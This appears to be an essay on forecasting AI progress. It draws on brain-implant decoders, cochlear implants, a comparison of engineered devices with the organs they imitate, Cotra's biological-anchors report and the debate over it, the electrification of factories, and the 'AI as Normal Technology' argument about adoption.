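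The first row comes from a trial listed in *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review of such implants. The second comes from *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023), which also reports that only 9.1 per cent of words were wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes the avatar, an animated face that speaks the decoded words, and reports that the participant in Card's trial maintained his accuracy for more than eight months.

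In two years, the record speed for communicating through a brain implant rose from a tenth to almost half that of natural conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute. Card's participant communicated more slowly, at his own pace, but with roughly a tenth of the errors in Willett's trial. He enrolled in 2023, and *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes how he later used the implant to operate his own computer. The signals still leave his head through wires that pierce the skin, like the power cables of the newest artificial hearts.

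### Electrodes over time

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed 56 studies from five decades and found that the number of nerve cells recorded at the same time had doubled about every 7.4 years, or grown by 10 per cent a year. They calculated that if this continued, researchers could be recording around 1,000 cells at once within 15 years. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) concludes that the prediction has largely held, since recordings of hundreds to thousands of cells are now routine. Few long-range forecasts about brain technology have come true, and this one simply extended a measured trend.

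Estimates of the doubling time differ widely. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven years. The blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (xcorr, 2021) used a newer dataset from *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai and colleagues, 2021) and got 4.5 years with a method that gives more weight to recent, larger recordings. A curve that allowed the growth rate to increase fitted the data better and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions. Growth has most likely sped up, but these estimates, based on much the same history, imply rates anywhere from 10 to 21 per cent a year.

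These counts come mostly from animals. The Transmitter's *Mini probe records neuronal activity in mouse brain over months* describes a probe with more than 5,000 recording sites, of which researchers can use 384 at a time. A mouse can carry two of these probes. The speech trials used 64-electrode arrays, two in Willett's participant and four in Card's. Better electrodes existed than those implanted in these patients, so engineering limits can't fully explain why the human counts have grown so slowly.

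### Did software improve faster than electrodes?

The software appears to have improved much faster than the electrodes. The record for decoded speech doubled about every ten months between 2021 and 2023, while even the fastest estimate has the number of nerve cells recorded with electrodes doubling only every 3.6 years. If both figures were sound, the comparison would be close to a controlled experiment, because the software and the electrodes are parts of the same device and fall under the same regulator.

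But much more than the software changed between trials. The 2021 trial placed its electrodes on the surface of the brain, where each one picks up the combined activity of many cells. Willett and colleagues inserted theirs into the tissue, where electrodes detect the firing of nearby cells, and they credit these high-resolution recordings with making their results possible. Both trials used 128 electrodes, so counting electrodes would show no hardware progress between them. Card's trial then doubled the number, and its participant was a different person with a different degree of paralysis.

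The two rates also measure different kinds of quantity. Decoding speed can't go far beyond 160 words a minute and errors can't fall below zero, so progress on both must soon slow, but the number of recorded cells could in principle keep doubling for about a century or longer because a human brain has roughly a hundred billion. Doubling the number of cells also doesn't double performance. When Stevenson and Kording used recorded cells to predict the activity of other cells, accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number recorded, so each doubling added about the same small amount.

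Keeping the recordings fixed and changing only the decoder gives a fairer comparison. Two public benchmarks make this possible. Brain-to-Text '24 contains recordings of about 12,000 sentences that Willett's participant attempted to say, and Brain-to-Text '25 contains about 11,000 from Card's. Anyone can train a new decoder on either set, with the electrodes, patient and surgery unchanged.

*End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) decoded the 2025 recordings without the language model, so that the score would reflect only how well the decoder read the brain signals. Its decoder got 23.8 per cent of characters wrong, about a fifth fewer than the decoder supplied with the benchmark. The researchers chose the best version of their decoder using the same 1,426 sentences on which they report this result, so the true error rate is probably somewhat higher. *MAS-BIT*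 (2026) uses the same recordings but scores its decoder on hidden sentences that play no part in choosing it, which is safer.

Errors fell by a fifth within about a year with no change to the implant. That is good progress, but far less than the tenfold drop in word errors between Willett's trial and Card's. The rest of that drop came from some mixture of more electrodes, better language models, a slower speaker and a different brain, and nobody can tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

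*MAS-BIT* comes closer to separating these causes because it trains one decoder on both patients' recordings. Since the software is the same, any difference in accuracy between the two must come from something else. However, the recordings differ in more than the number of electrodes. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) notes that the 2024 sentences are conversational and attempted aloud, while the 2025 set mixes more varied texts and includes silent speech. A cleaner experiment would be to discard the signals from half of one patient's electrodes, retrain the decoder, and compare the drop in accuracy with the gain from a year of software improvements.

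Language models complicate the comparison further. They can guess a missing word from its neighbours, so a system can produce better sentences without reading the brain any better. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, describes a method that uses brain scanners rather than implants to reconstruct sentences a person was listening to. It scored 0.820 with real recordings and 0.794 with noise. Speech implants depend far more on the brain signal than this method does, but some of their recent improvement surely comes from language models developed for other purposes.

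The decoders in speech implants are themselves machine-learning systems. If they improved quickly because machine learning did, they are an example of recent AI progress, and a forecaster who already counts AI benchmarks shouldn't treat the implants as independent evidence about software.

Regulators also treat decoders and electrodes differently. A research team can retrain a decoder between sessions, but new electrodes need safety tests, permission and a surgeon, and a patient who already has an implant usually keeps it. Some of the gap between the two therefore reflects how rarely anyone is allowed to change the hardware, rather than how hard it is to improve.

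Software does improve faster than hardware in these devices, though how much faster is unknown. The cochlear implant is the better guide to how long this advantage lasts, because it has thirty more years of history. Its software produced one large improvement within a few hours of testing, and for the next three decades the electrodes limited further gains. Unprocessed vision with PRIMA has already reached the hardware's limit. Speech decoders may still be able to extract much more information from 256 electrodes, and if so they will keep improving for some years before they reach their hardware limit too.

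An AI model may depend on a part that improves slowly, as a cochlear implant depends on its electrodes. For a system that designs drugs, this could be the laboratory experiments that test its ideas. Such a part is harder to name for a system that writes and tests software. Forecasters who expect AI progress to stall, as speech recognition with cochlear implants did, should be able to identify the slow part, and those who expect smooth growth should explain why there isn't one.

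### How long approval takes

Most patients cannot get an implant, even one that works, until a regulator approves it. The table shows how long four inventions took to get US approval.

| Invention | Starting point | US approval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-electrode cochlear implant | First operation, 1961 | 1984 | 23 |
| Multi-electrode cochlear implant | Prototype with 20 electrodes, 1978 | 1985 | 7 |
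| Interleaved pulses | Idea, 1989 | By 1996 | About 7 |
| NeuroPace epilepsy implant | Company founded, 1997 | 2013 | 16 |

NeuroPace makes a device that detects the start of a seizure in the brain and sends pulses to stop it. Its sixteen years included inventing the device, building it and testing it in patients, so the regulator's review accounts for only part of the delay. Regulation also accounts for only part of the delay for House's implant, which changed a great deal between 1961 and 1984. Researchers in his field also had to persuade critics. In 1977 a team at the University of Pittsburgh published an independent evaluation of people who already had cochlear implants. Henkel credits it with making the implants respectable and bringing in government research money.

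Studies of medicine as a whole have the same problem with starting points. People often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed 23 papers on such delays in 2011 and found that several estimated 17 years, but those papers measured between different events, so their agreement means less than it seems to. A delay counted from the first laboratory result will be much longer than one counted from the first successful trial, even for the same treatment.

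As with the artificial heart, delays like these help forecast when hospitals will use an AI system, but not when it will first be able to do the work. The length of the delay also depends on more than the technology. Discover (1996) reported that an Austrian and a Belgian company were already using a version of Wilson's interleaved pulses in their implants, while an American manufacturer had only recently received approval for its own.

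## How engineered devices compare with the organs they imitate

Forecasters can also learn about AI from artificial organs by measuring how much more energy these devices need than natural organs for the same work. This helps show how well a device does the organ's job, which dates of invention and approval do not. If engineered devices usually need more energy by a similar factor, a forecaster could apply that factor to the brain to estimate how much computing a machine would need to match it.

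In a short document with figures from about 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, compared engineered devices with the organs they imitate. The blogger Scott Alexander credits the document to Christiano in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) and explains how Ajeya Cotra used it in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI.

### Christiano's table

Christiano gave each gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A device that is two orders of magnitude worse on energy than the organ it imitates uses a hundred times as much.

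| Device | What he compared | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 1 to 2 worse |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 2 worse |
| V100 computer chip | Calculations per second per watt | 1 to 2 worse |
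| V100 computer chip | Energy to manufacture | 4 worse |
| Light detector | Performance for a given power | 3 to 4 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 2 worse |

He concluded that engineered devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts, and that manufacturing costs add a further factor of 100 to 10,000. The gaps seemed smaller and more alike than he had expected.

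The engineered devices in the table range from ten times better than their biological counterparts to ten thousand times worse. Some rows also disagree with his own calculations. He estimated that an industrial plant for storing energy as gas would take about 20,000 hours to store the energy used to build it, while a liver takes about 12. That is a factor of roughly 1,700, or three orders of magnitude, but he entered two in the table. For the manufacture of the V100, a chip that Nvidia designed for AI, he settled on five orders of magnitude but entered four.

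The manufacturing figures are the weakest, because Christiano converted prices into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour. A $15,000 dialysis machine shared by 15 patients costs $1,000 per patient, which he counted as 20,000 kilowatt-hours. A kidney contains about 0.2 kilowatt-hours of food energy, so by this measure the machine is 100,000 times worse. He reduced his estimate to about 10,000 times because the machine's price also covers patents and profit.

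The size of a gap also depends on when someone measures it. By Christiano's figures, the V100 did more than 6,000 times as many calculations per watt as an ordinary processor from 2000. He thought the true improvement was nearer a thousandfold, which would still make the gap between chips and brains three orders of magnitude wider in 2000 than in his table. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about solar power, which was several orders of magnitude worse than plants a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now.

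### The dialysis machine, step by step

A dialysis machine cleans the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed. Christiano found that the machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts and that a patient needs it for about 10 hours a week, or 6 per cent of the time. Averaged over the week, that comes to about 170 watts.

He had no figure for the kidneys' energy use, so he guessed. The whole body uses about 80 watts and the kidneys make up about 0.5 per cent of its mass, so they would use 0.4 watts if every tissue used energy at the same rate. He rounded this to 0.5. By this estimate, the machine uses 340 times as much energy as the kidneys, or about two and a half orders of magnitude more.

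But tissues use energy at different rates, and kidneys are among the most demanding. They filter about 180 litres of fluid from the blood each day and return almost all of it, and pumping the salt back takes a lot of energy. Physiologists can measure this energy use from the oxygen the kidneys remove from the blood. At rest, the kidneys use about 18 millilitres of oxygen a minute, around 7 per cent of the body's total, which corresponds to about 6 watts. Christiano's guess was too low by a factor of twelve, and correcting it cuts the gap from a factor of 340 to a factor of 28.

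This correction still assumes that the machine does everything a kidney does. Ordinary dialysis three times a week removes small waste molecules at about a tenth of the rate of healthy kidneys. It also doesn't make the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production or activate vitamin D, so patients often need drugs for both. If we count the machine as doing a tenth of the kidneys' work, we should compare it with 0.6 watts rather than 6.

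| Assumption | Kidneys | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess | 0.5 watts | 170 watts | 340 |
| Measured energy use | 6 watts | 170 watts | 28 |
| Measured, with credit for a tenth of the work | 0.6 watts | 170 watts | 280 |

The final ratio is close to the original one, but only because two large errors happened to cancel. Correcting just one of them would have changed the estimate by a factor of about ten. Most of the other rows use similarly rough arithmetic, so tenfold differences between them probably mean little.

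### The organs nobody tried to build

Christiano noticed that his sample leaves out some of the worst cases. An implant a hundred times less efficient than the organ would often be useless, so nobody invests in one and there is no device to measure. A natural heart uses about 2.5 watts. An artificial heart that needed 250 watts would drain a two-kilogram lithium battery in about an hour and a half, and much of the energy would heat the patient's chest. Any artificial heart that reaches patients must therefore be fairly close to a natural heart in efficiency.

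The dialysis machine can be so wasteful because it stands beside the patient and plugs into the wall. If all artificial organs had to fit inside the body, it would be missing from the table too. The average gap between existing devices and the organs they imitate is therefore probably smaller than it would be across all the organs engineers might want to copy.

Researchers don't understand many of the liver's functions well enough to try to reproduce them, and Christiano worried that this might be true of exactly the hardest things biology does. If the brain is like the liver in this respect, we can learn little from its efficiency about how hard it would be to replace.

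Software doesn't need portable power, so a computer that uses a hundred times as much power as a brain can still be worth building. Christiano estimated that the brain does up to 1,000 trillion calculations a second on 20 watts, and that a V100 chip does 50 trillion on 300 watts. Twenty of these chips could match the brain's rate using 6 kilowatts, which is 300 times the brain's power. He thought a fairer comparison would lower that factor to about 30.

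### From organs to a date

Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. She wanted to know when a company could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI system, and she used the brain to help estimate how much that would take. Computation can be measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

She started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Astral Codex Ten explains a middle value of 10<sup>15</sup> by the brain's roughly 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each of which passes on about one signal a second. She then used Christiano's table to help decide whether a machine would need more operations than a brain. She also compared AI programs with animals of apparently similar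 computing capacity, such as a StarCraft-playing program with a honeybee. She settled on ten times as many operations as a brain, or 10<sup>16</sup> a second.

The table gives only loose support for this step. Most of its gaps concern energy, whereas Cotra needed an operation count. A chip that uses thirty times as much energy per operation costs more to run, but it doesn't need thirty times as many operations to solve a problem. The table also doesn't test a further assumption the penalty requires, that engineers fall short of evolution by about as much in designing ways to think as in designing pumps and cameras.

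Training a system takes far more computation than running it, and Cotra estimated the amount in six ways, which she called biological anchors.

| Anchor | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, learns from tasks of minutes | 10<sup>30</sup> | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of hours | 10<sup>33</sup> | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of years | 10<sup>36</sup> | 15% |
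| One human childhood | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5% |
| All of animal evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| Network with as many adjustable values as the human genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |

The childhood figure is the brain's 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second multiplied by the roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds it takes to grow up. The weights on the six anchors add up to 90 per cent. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that Cotra reserved the other 10 per cent for the possibility that all six are much too low.

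To turn these figures into a date, Cotra had to forecast how fast the cost of training would fall and how much companies would pay. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so a training run of 10<sup>33</sup> would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. She estimated a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052.

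On these assumptions, the computation a company can effectively use grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, so each tenfold increase in the computation required delays AI by about two and a half years. The delay rises to about four years once spending can grow no faster than the economy. Whether a device is a hundred or a thousand times worse than an organ therefore changes the date by only a few years. The growth rates, which Christiano's table does not include, matter far more.

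### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, rejected the whole method of forecasting AGI from comparisons with the brain. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is meaningless, and he argued that they will use computation just as differently. He wrote that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", meaning that we know neither how the brain turns computation into thought nor how the first AGI will.

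Yudkowsky's main historical example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power and, in Yudkowsky's account, predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached Moravec's threshold in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano objected that this misread Moravec, who had written that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Christiano took the forecast for AI to be somewhere between those dates, with wide margins, which would mean that Moravec hasn't yet been proved wrong.

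Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if no better measure were available and AI improved systematically as its power use rose, showed insect-like abilities at about an insect's power level, and was approaching that of a human brain. He thought that computation met conditions of this kind and watts did not.

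This is a good answer to the comparison with watts, since extra computation has made AI systems better. It is weaker evidence that the brain's computation is the right threshold, because AI could improve steadily with computation and still reach human level at a thousandth of that amount, or at a thousand times as much.

Karnofsky makes a more modest claim for the method in the title of another essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy explained how the brain could provide an upper bound. If evolution found the best possible algorithm, engineers will match the brain once they have as much computation, and sooner if it found a worse one. But she noted that this only works if engineers always find good algorithms soon after they have the computers to run them.

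Yudkowsky doubted that algorithms improve as smoothly as Cotra assumed. He argued that her rate implied they had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006. A programmer with 2006 techniques and 50 times the computing power should then be able to reproduce any AI system of 2021, which he thought was plainly false.

Christiano replied by comparing chess programs. With modern algorithms, someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware, they would have needed well under a thousandth of it. Hardware therefore looks much more important for reaching the 1995 standard. But algorithms look more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because no realistic amount of extra computing would bring the 1995 program up to it. Christiano's comparison supports Cotra's emphasis on computation, but also Yudkowsky's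 claim that new algorithms do things that old ones can't do with any affordable amount of computing.

### Ships, aeroplanes and the quantity that matters

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander parodies Cotra's method. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he decides that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon, which he takes to be 350 kilometres wide, about a tenth of its true size. The largest ship of 1858 is 200 metres long, and ship lengths double every 18 years. A Moon-sized ship would be 1,750 times longer, which takes 10.8 doublings, so he predicts spaceships in 2052. Alexander admits that he adjusted the numbers to get the same year as Cotra.

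The Victorian scientist extrapolates something easy to measure, but spaceflight needed the rocket. Cotra argued in defence that computation and understanding can partly replace each other. With enough computation, engineers could rerun evolution until a mind appeared, even if they had no idea how to build one, and better ideas reduce the computation required. Alexander imagines the Victorian scientist replying that a long enough ship, stood on its end, would also reach space.

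The scientist in the parody could have discovered his mistake in 1858 by checking whether bigger ships were getting any closer to space. The *Great Eastern* was twice as long as the largest ship of 1843 but no closer to reaching space. AI systems trained with more computation, by contrast, have generally performed better. This doesn't prove that computation alone will be enough, but it is the main evidence for Cotra's approach, and the parody leaves it out.

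Daniel Kokotajlo found a case where a similar forecast would have worked. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he imagines someone in the late 1800s predicting that aeroplanes will arrive within a few years of engines that match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A sceptic replies that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed countless generations to produce these abilities. Data on historical engines, collected by a research assistant for Kokotajlo, show that the Wright brothers flew at about the time engines reached that ratio. He concludes that the Wrights' insights and experiments determined who would invent the aeroplane, but not in which decade.

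He claims that more power increases the number of designs that work, so inventors need less skill or luck to find one. He expects larger neural networks and longer training to help AI researchers in the same way. He doesn't claim that a stronger engine makes a bad design work, and Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed with any motor.

Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to criticise a common argument for long timelines, which says that AI must be far off because the brain has some important property that AI lacks. Aeroplanes never matched the energy efficiency of birds and didn't need to. They did need steering, but inventors worked that out soon after they had good engines. The argument therefore has to show both that AI needs the missing property and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computation. He thinks the ability to learn from little data is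 a serious candidate for such a property. Someone running a company can't make thousands of expensive mistakes to learn, and decades of research had not produced machines that learn as quickly as people do.

Kokotajlo says that one invention is weak evidence, and he wanted someone to check whether flight was typical. The artificial heart suggests that it may not be. Machines outside the body could pump as much blood as a heart before the federal programme began in 1964, but dealing with clots, infection and portable power took decades more. An analyst who treated pumping strength as the key quantity would have forecast the artificial heart's arrival far too early.

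AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposes a study that could settle this. The group planned to collect about thirty problems with both evolved and engineered solutions, including flying, pumping blood and detecting light, and to record how long engineers took to reach half of nature's performance, then to match it and double it. This would have added the rates of progress that Christiano's table lacks, but the project page lists no results.

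### How the 2020 forecast has fared

When Cotra released her report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux", and she later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she had meant to make a somewhat conservative case. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives her 2020 results as roughly a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040.

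Some of the forecast's inputs can already be compared with what happened, though its median of 2050 can't be scored yet. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander uses a review by John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against recent data and projections from Epoch AI. Alexander finds that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. But she and Davidson expected effective computation, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while Crox's figure was 10.7-fold.

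Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra assumed that they would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 200 per cent, a threefold improvement. She relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She then lowered this rate because she expected progress to be harder on transformative AI than on a narrow test. Without that adjustment, the study would still have given her only about 70 per cent a year. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was an easy one.

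This kind of error compounds. If effective computation grows three times as fast as expected each year, it is more than 200 times the expected amount after five years, far more than the tenfold penalty that Cotra derived partly from Christiano's table. The choice of anchor also mattered little. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days barely changes the result.

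With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander observes that this matches current opinion, but that doesn't confirm it. If AGI does not arrive until 2050, Cotra will have been right about the date but wrong about the growth rate, perhaps because the true requirement was higher than any of the central anchors.

Yudkowsky's record is also mixed so far. He expected AI earlier than Cotra did, and opinion has moved toward his view. But he expected new methods to make calculations like hers irrelevant, and Alexander judged that this had not happened by early 2026.

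Cotra published a spreadsheet so that readers could test her assumptions, and in 2022 Alexander changed several of them at once. He assumed faster algorithmic progress but lower spending and a slower fall in prices. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but these changes partly offset one another, so the small shift is not good evidence that the forecast was robust. Even his faster rate of algorithmic progress was only about 1.6-fold a year, roughly half the rate he reported in 2026.

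## How long adoption took for factory electricity and self-driving cars

A technology has no impact until people use it, so a forecast of transformative AI like Cotra's has to leave time for adoption as well as research. Two histories suggest that adoption can take decades. American factories had good electric motors long before they used them well, and a computer steered a car across the United States 25 years before the public could ride in driverless cars.

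### Electric motors in factories

The economist Paul David made electricity the standard precedent for slow adoption. By the late 1980s, companies had been buying computers for two decades with little visible effect on productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) pointed out that electricity had looked just as disappointing at the same age. Edison's light bulb and first power stations were as old in 1900 as Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor were when David wrote. In 1899, 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

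In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), the energy analyst Warren Devine gives figures for the spread of motors and for factory productivity. The productivity figures use an index in which 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 127 | 78 |
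| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919, then by 72 per cent in the next ten years. Most of the gain therefore came once electric motors supplied at least half of factory power.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the delay to how factories distributed power. A steam engine or water wheel turned a long steel shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines below. The shaft and belts ran all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, whether or not that suited the work.

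The first factory motors, in 1883, only replaced the steam engine. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, got its power from a dam upriver, but one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts, and the factory floor stayed as it was.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. General Electric used 43 motors at its plant in Schenectady, New York, so it could switch off one workshop without stopping the others. Factories that grouped their machines typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving hardly changed the price of the goods.

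The big gains came from putting a motor on every machine, which removed the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space where the belts had been. A broken motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarised reports that factories often produced 20 or 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The US Government Printing Office made room for 40 more presses. These reports came from enthusiasts who spoke about electric motors at technical meetings, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Engineers knew by 1901 what a redesigned factory could do, but the gains barely appeared in the national figures until the 1920s.

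### Why the gain came late

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow pace of adoption mainly to old factories that still worked. A manufacturer with a sound building full of shafts and belts would often have lost money by replacing it. A former employee of a shoe factory in Maine told Devine that it used a motor to turn its old shafts until 1962. Electricity companies had more success with firms putting up new buildings, so the pace depended partly on how often manufacturers needed a new building.

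The equipment also had to change. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range to take individual motors. Each individual motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest work, whereas a shared motor could be smaller because some of its machines would be idle. Giving every machine a motor therefore often required five to seven times as much motor capacity. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it hard to say which arrangement was better without knowing a factory's exact conditions.

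A factory that moved from shared to individual motors added a lot of electric horsepower without electrifying any more machines, so the table's 78 per cent for 1929 probably overstates the share of machinery that ran on electricity.

David and Wright say that the change sped up substantially only after 1914 to 1917, when electricity from the regional power companies became much cheaper. Atack and Bateman's horsepower figures, in *Power in manufacturing*, suggest a steadier process. On their totals, which differ slightly from Devine's, motors accounted for about 12 per cent of factory power in 1904, 25 per cent in 1909, 39 per cent in 1914 and 55 per cent in 1919. The share rose by about 14 points in each of the first two five-year periods and 16 in the third. The source of the electricity changed more than the pace of adoption did. Factories bought the electricity for 36 per cent of their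 motor capacity in 1909 and 57 per cent in 1919, and generated the rest themselves. Cheap power may have mattered most for the redesign of factories in the 1920s, which these totals don't measure.

Electricity also explains only part of the productivity surge of the 1920s. David and Wright find that factory output, relative to labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests causes that affected all of manufacturing. They identify two, electrification and the end of mass immigration from Europe after 1914. Relative to prices, hourly pay in industry was 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, so employers had good reason to use each worker's time better. Someone who understood electric motors perfectly in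 1900 could not have predicted when the surge would come, because it also depended on a world war and new immigration laws that they could not have foreseen.

Converting a factory to electricity did not automatically make it more productive, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company started lending motors to manufacturers with free engineering help. A company that subscribes to an AI system doesn't have to replace a building or machinery, but it still has to reorganise its work. An office that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is in much the same position as the mill in Taftville.

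The records don't show how much of the delay came from old buildings and how much from learning to use motors well, so they aren't enough to predict how much of that delay will recur with AI. New companies have an advantage either way, since they can design their work around AI from the start, as new factories did with motors.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four things that people often confuse. Invention produces new methods that improve what AI can do, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows. Diffusion may require changes to companies,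 social norms and laws, so it can take much longer than invention.

Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as an example. A language model is the method, and a code editor built around it is the product. People who use the editor to make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful. Separating method, product and early adopters is a finer division than the one between capability and adoption, because a model can have an ability for some time before anyone builds a good product around it.

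The essay argues that AI spreads slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous. According to Prospect, a British magazine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, even if language models keep improving quickly. They note that hospital programs for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often fail in real use. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers found that one widely used program had missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases.

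Slow effects can still be large, as when electricity eventually transformed manufacturing. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which announces a talk by Narayanan, says he believes the effects of advanced AI will unfold slowly even if they are transformative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is already spreading unusually fast, often because people use it without waiting for institutional approval. Its evidence includes a chart of how quickly recent products gained users and a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

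One reader pointed out that the survey covered only doctors who already used language models for general purposes, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all doctors who rely on them. Another objected that the chart counted users rather than the share of the population. The reply was that the chart covered only about twenty years, too short a time for population growth to matter much. That is a fair answer, but signing up for a free website may not be comparable to adopting a technology.

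A third reader agreed that people use language models a lot, but thought the important question for AI safety was how soon AI systems would control real processes. This reader still had to sign many documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the recipients started using email. Hundreds of millions of people could use AI every week while almost no hospital, court or bank lets it make decisions unsupervised.

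Much of the argument about speed disappears once we separate capability from adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor can be right that hospitals adopt AI slowly, and the AI Futures Project can be right that people adopt chatbots quickly. They still disagree about how capable AI will become, and whether slow adoption in the rest of society would hold back a very capable system. An AI system that does AI research needs only one adopter, the company that built it. Slow adoption by hospitals would then do little to delay the next system, unless the company depended on them for money or data.

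The two sides also disagree about whether AI far beyond human ability makes sense as an idea. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and that their account of how people and AI will divide work does not apply to it. If such a system arrived, their forecast of gradual change would be of little use. In a later joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until far stronger systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. The history of factory motors can't show when they will arrive, because it covers what people did with a machine that already worked.

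### Firms and individual users

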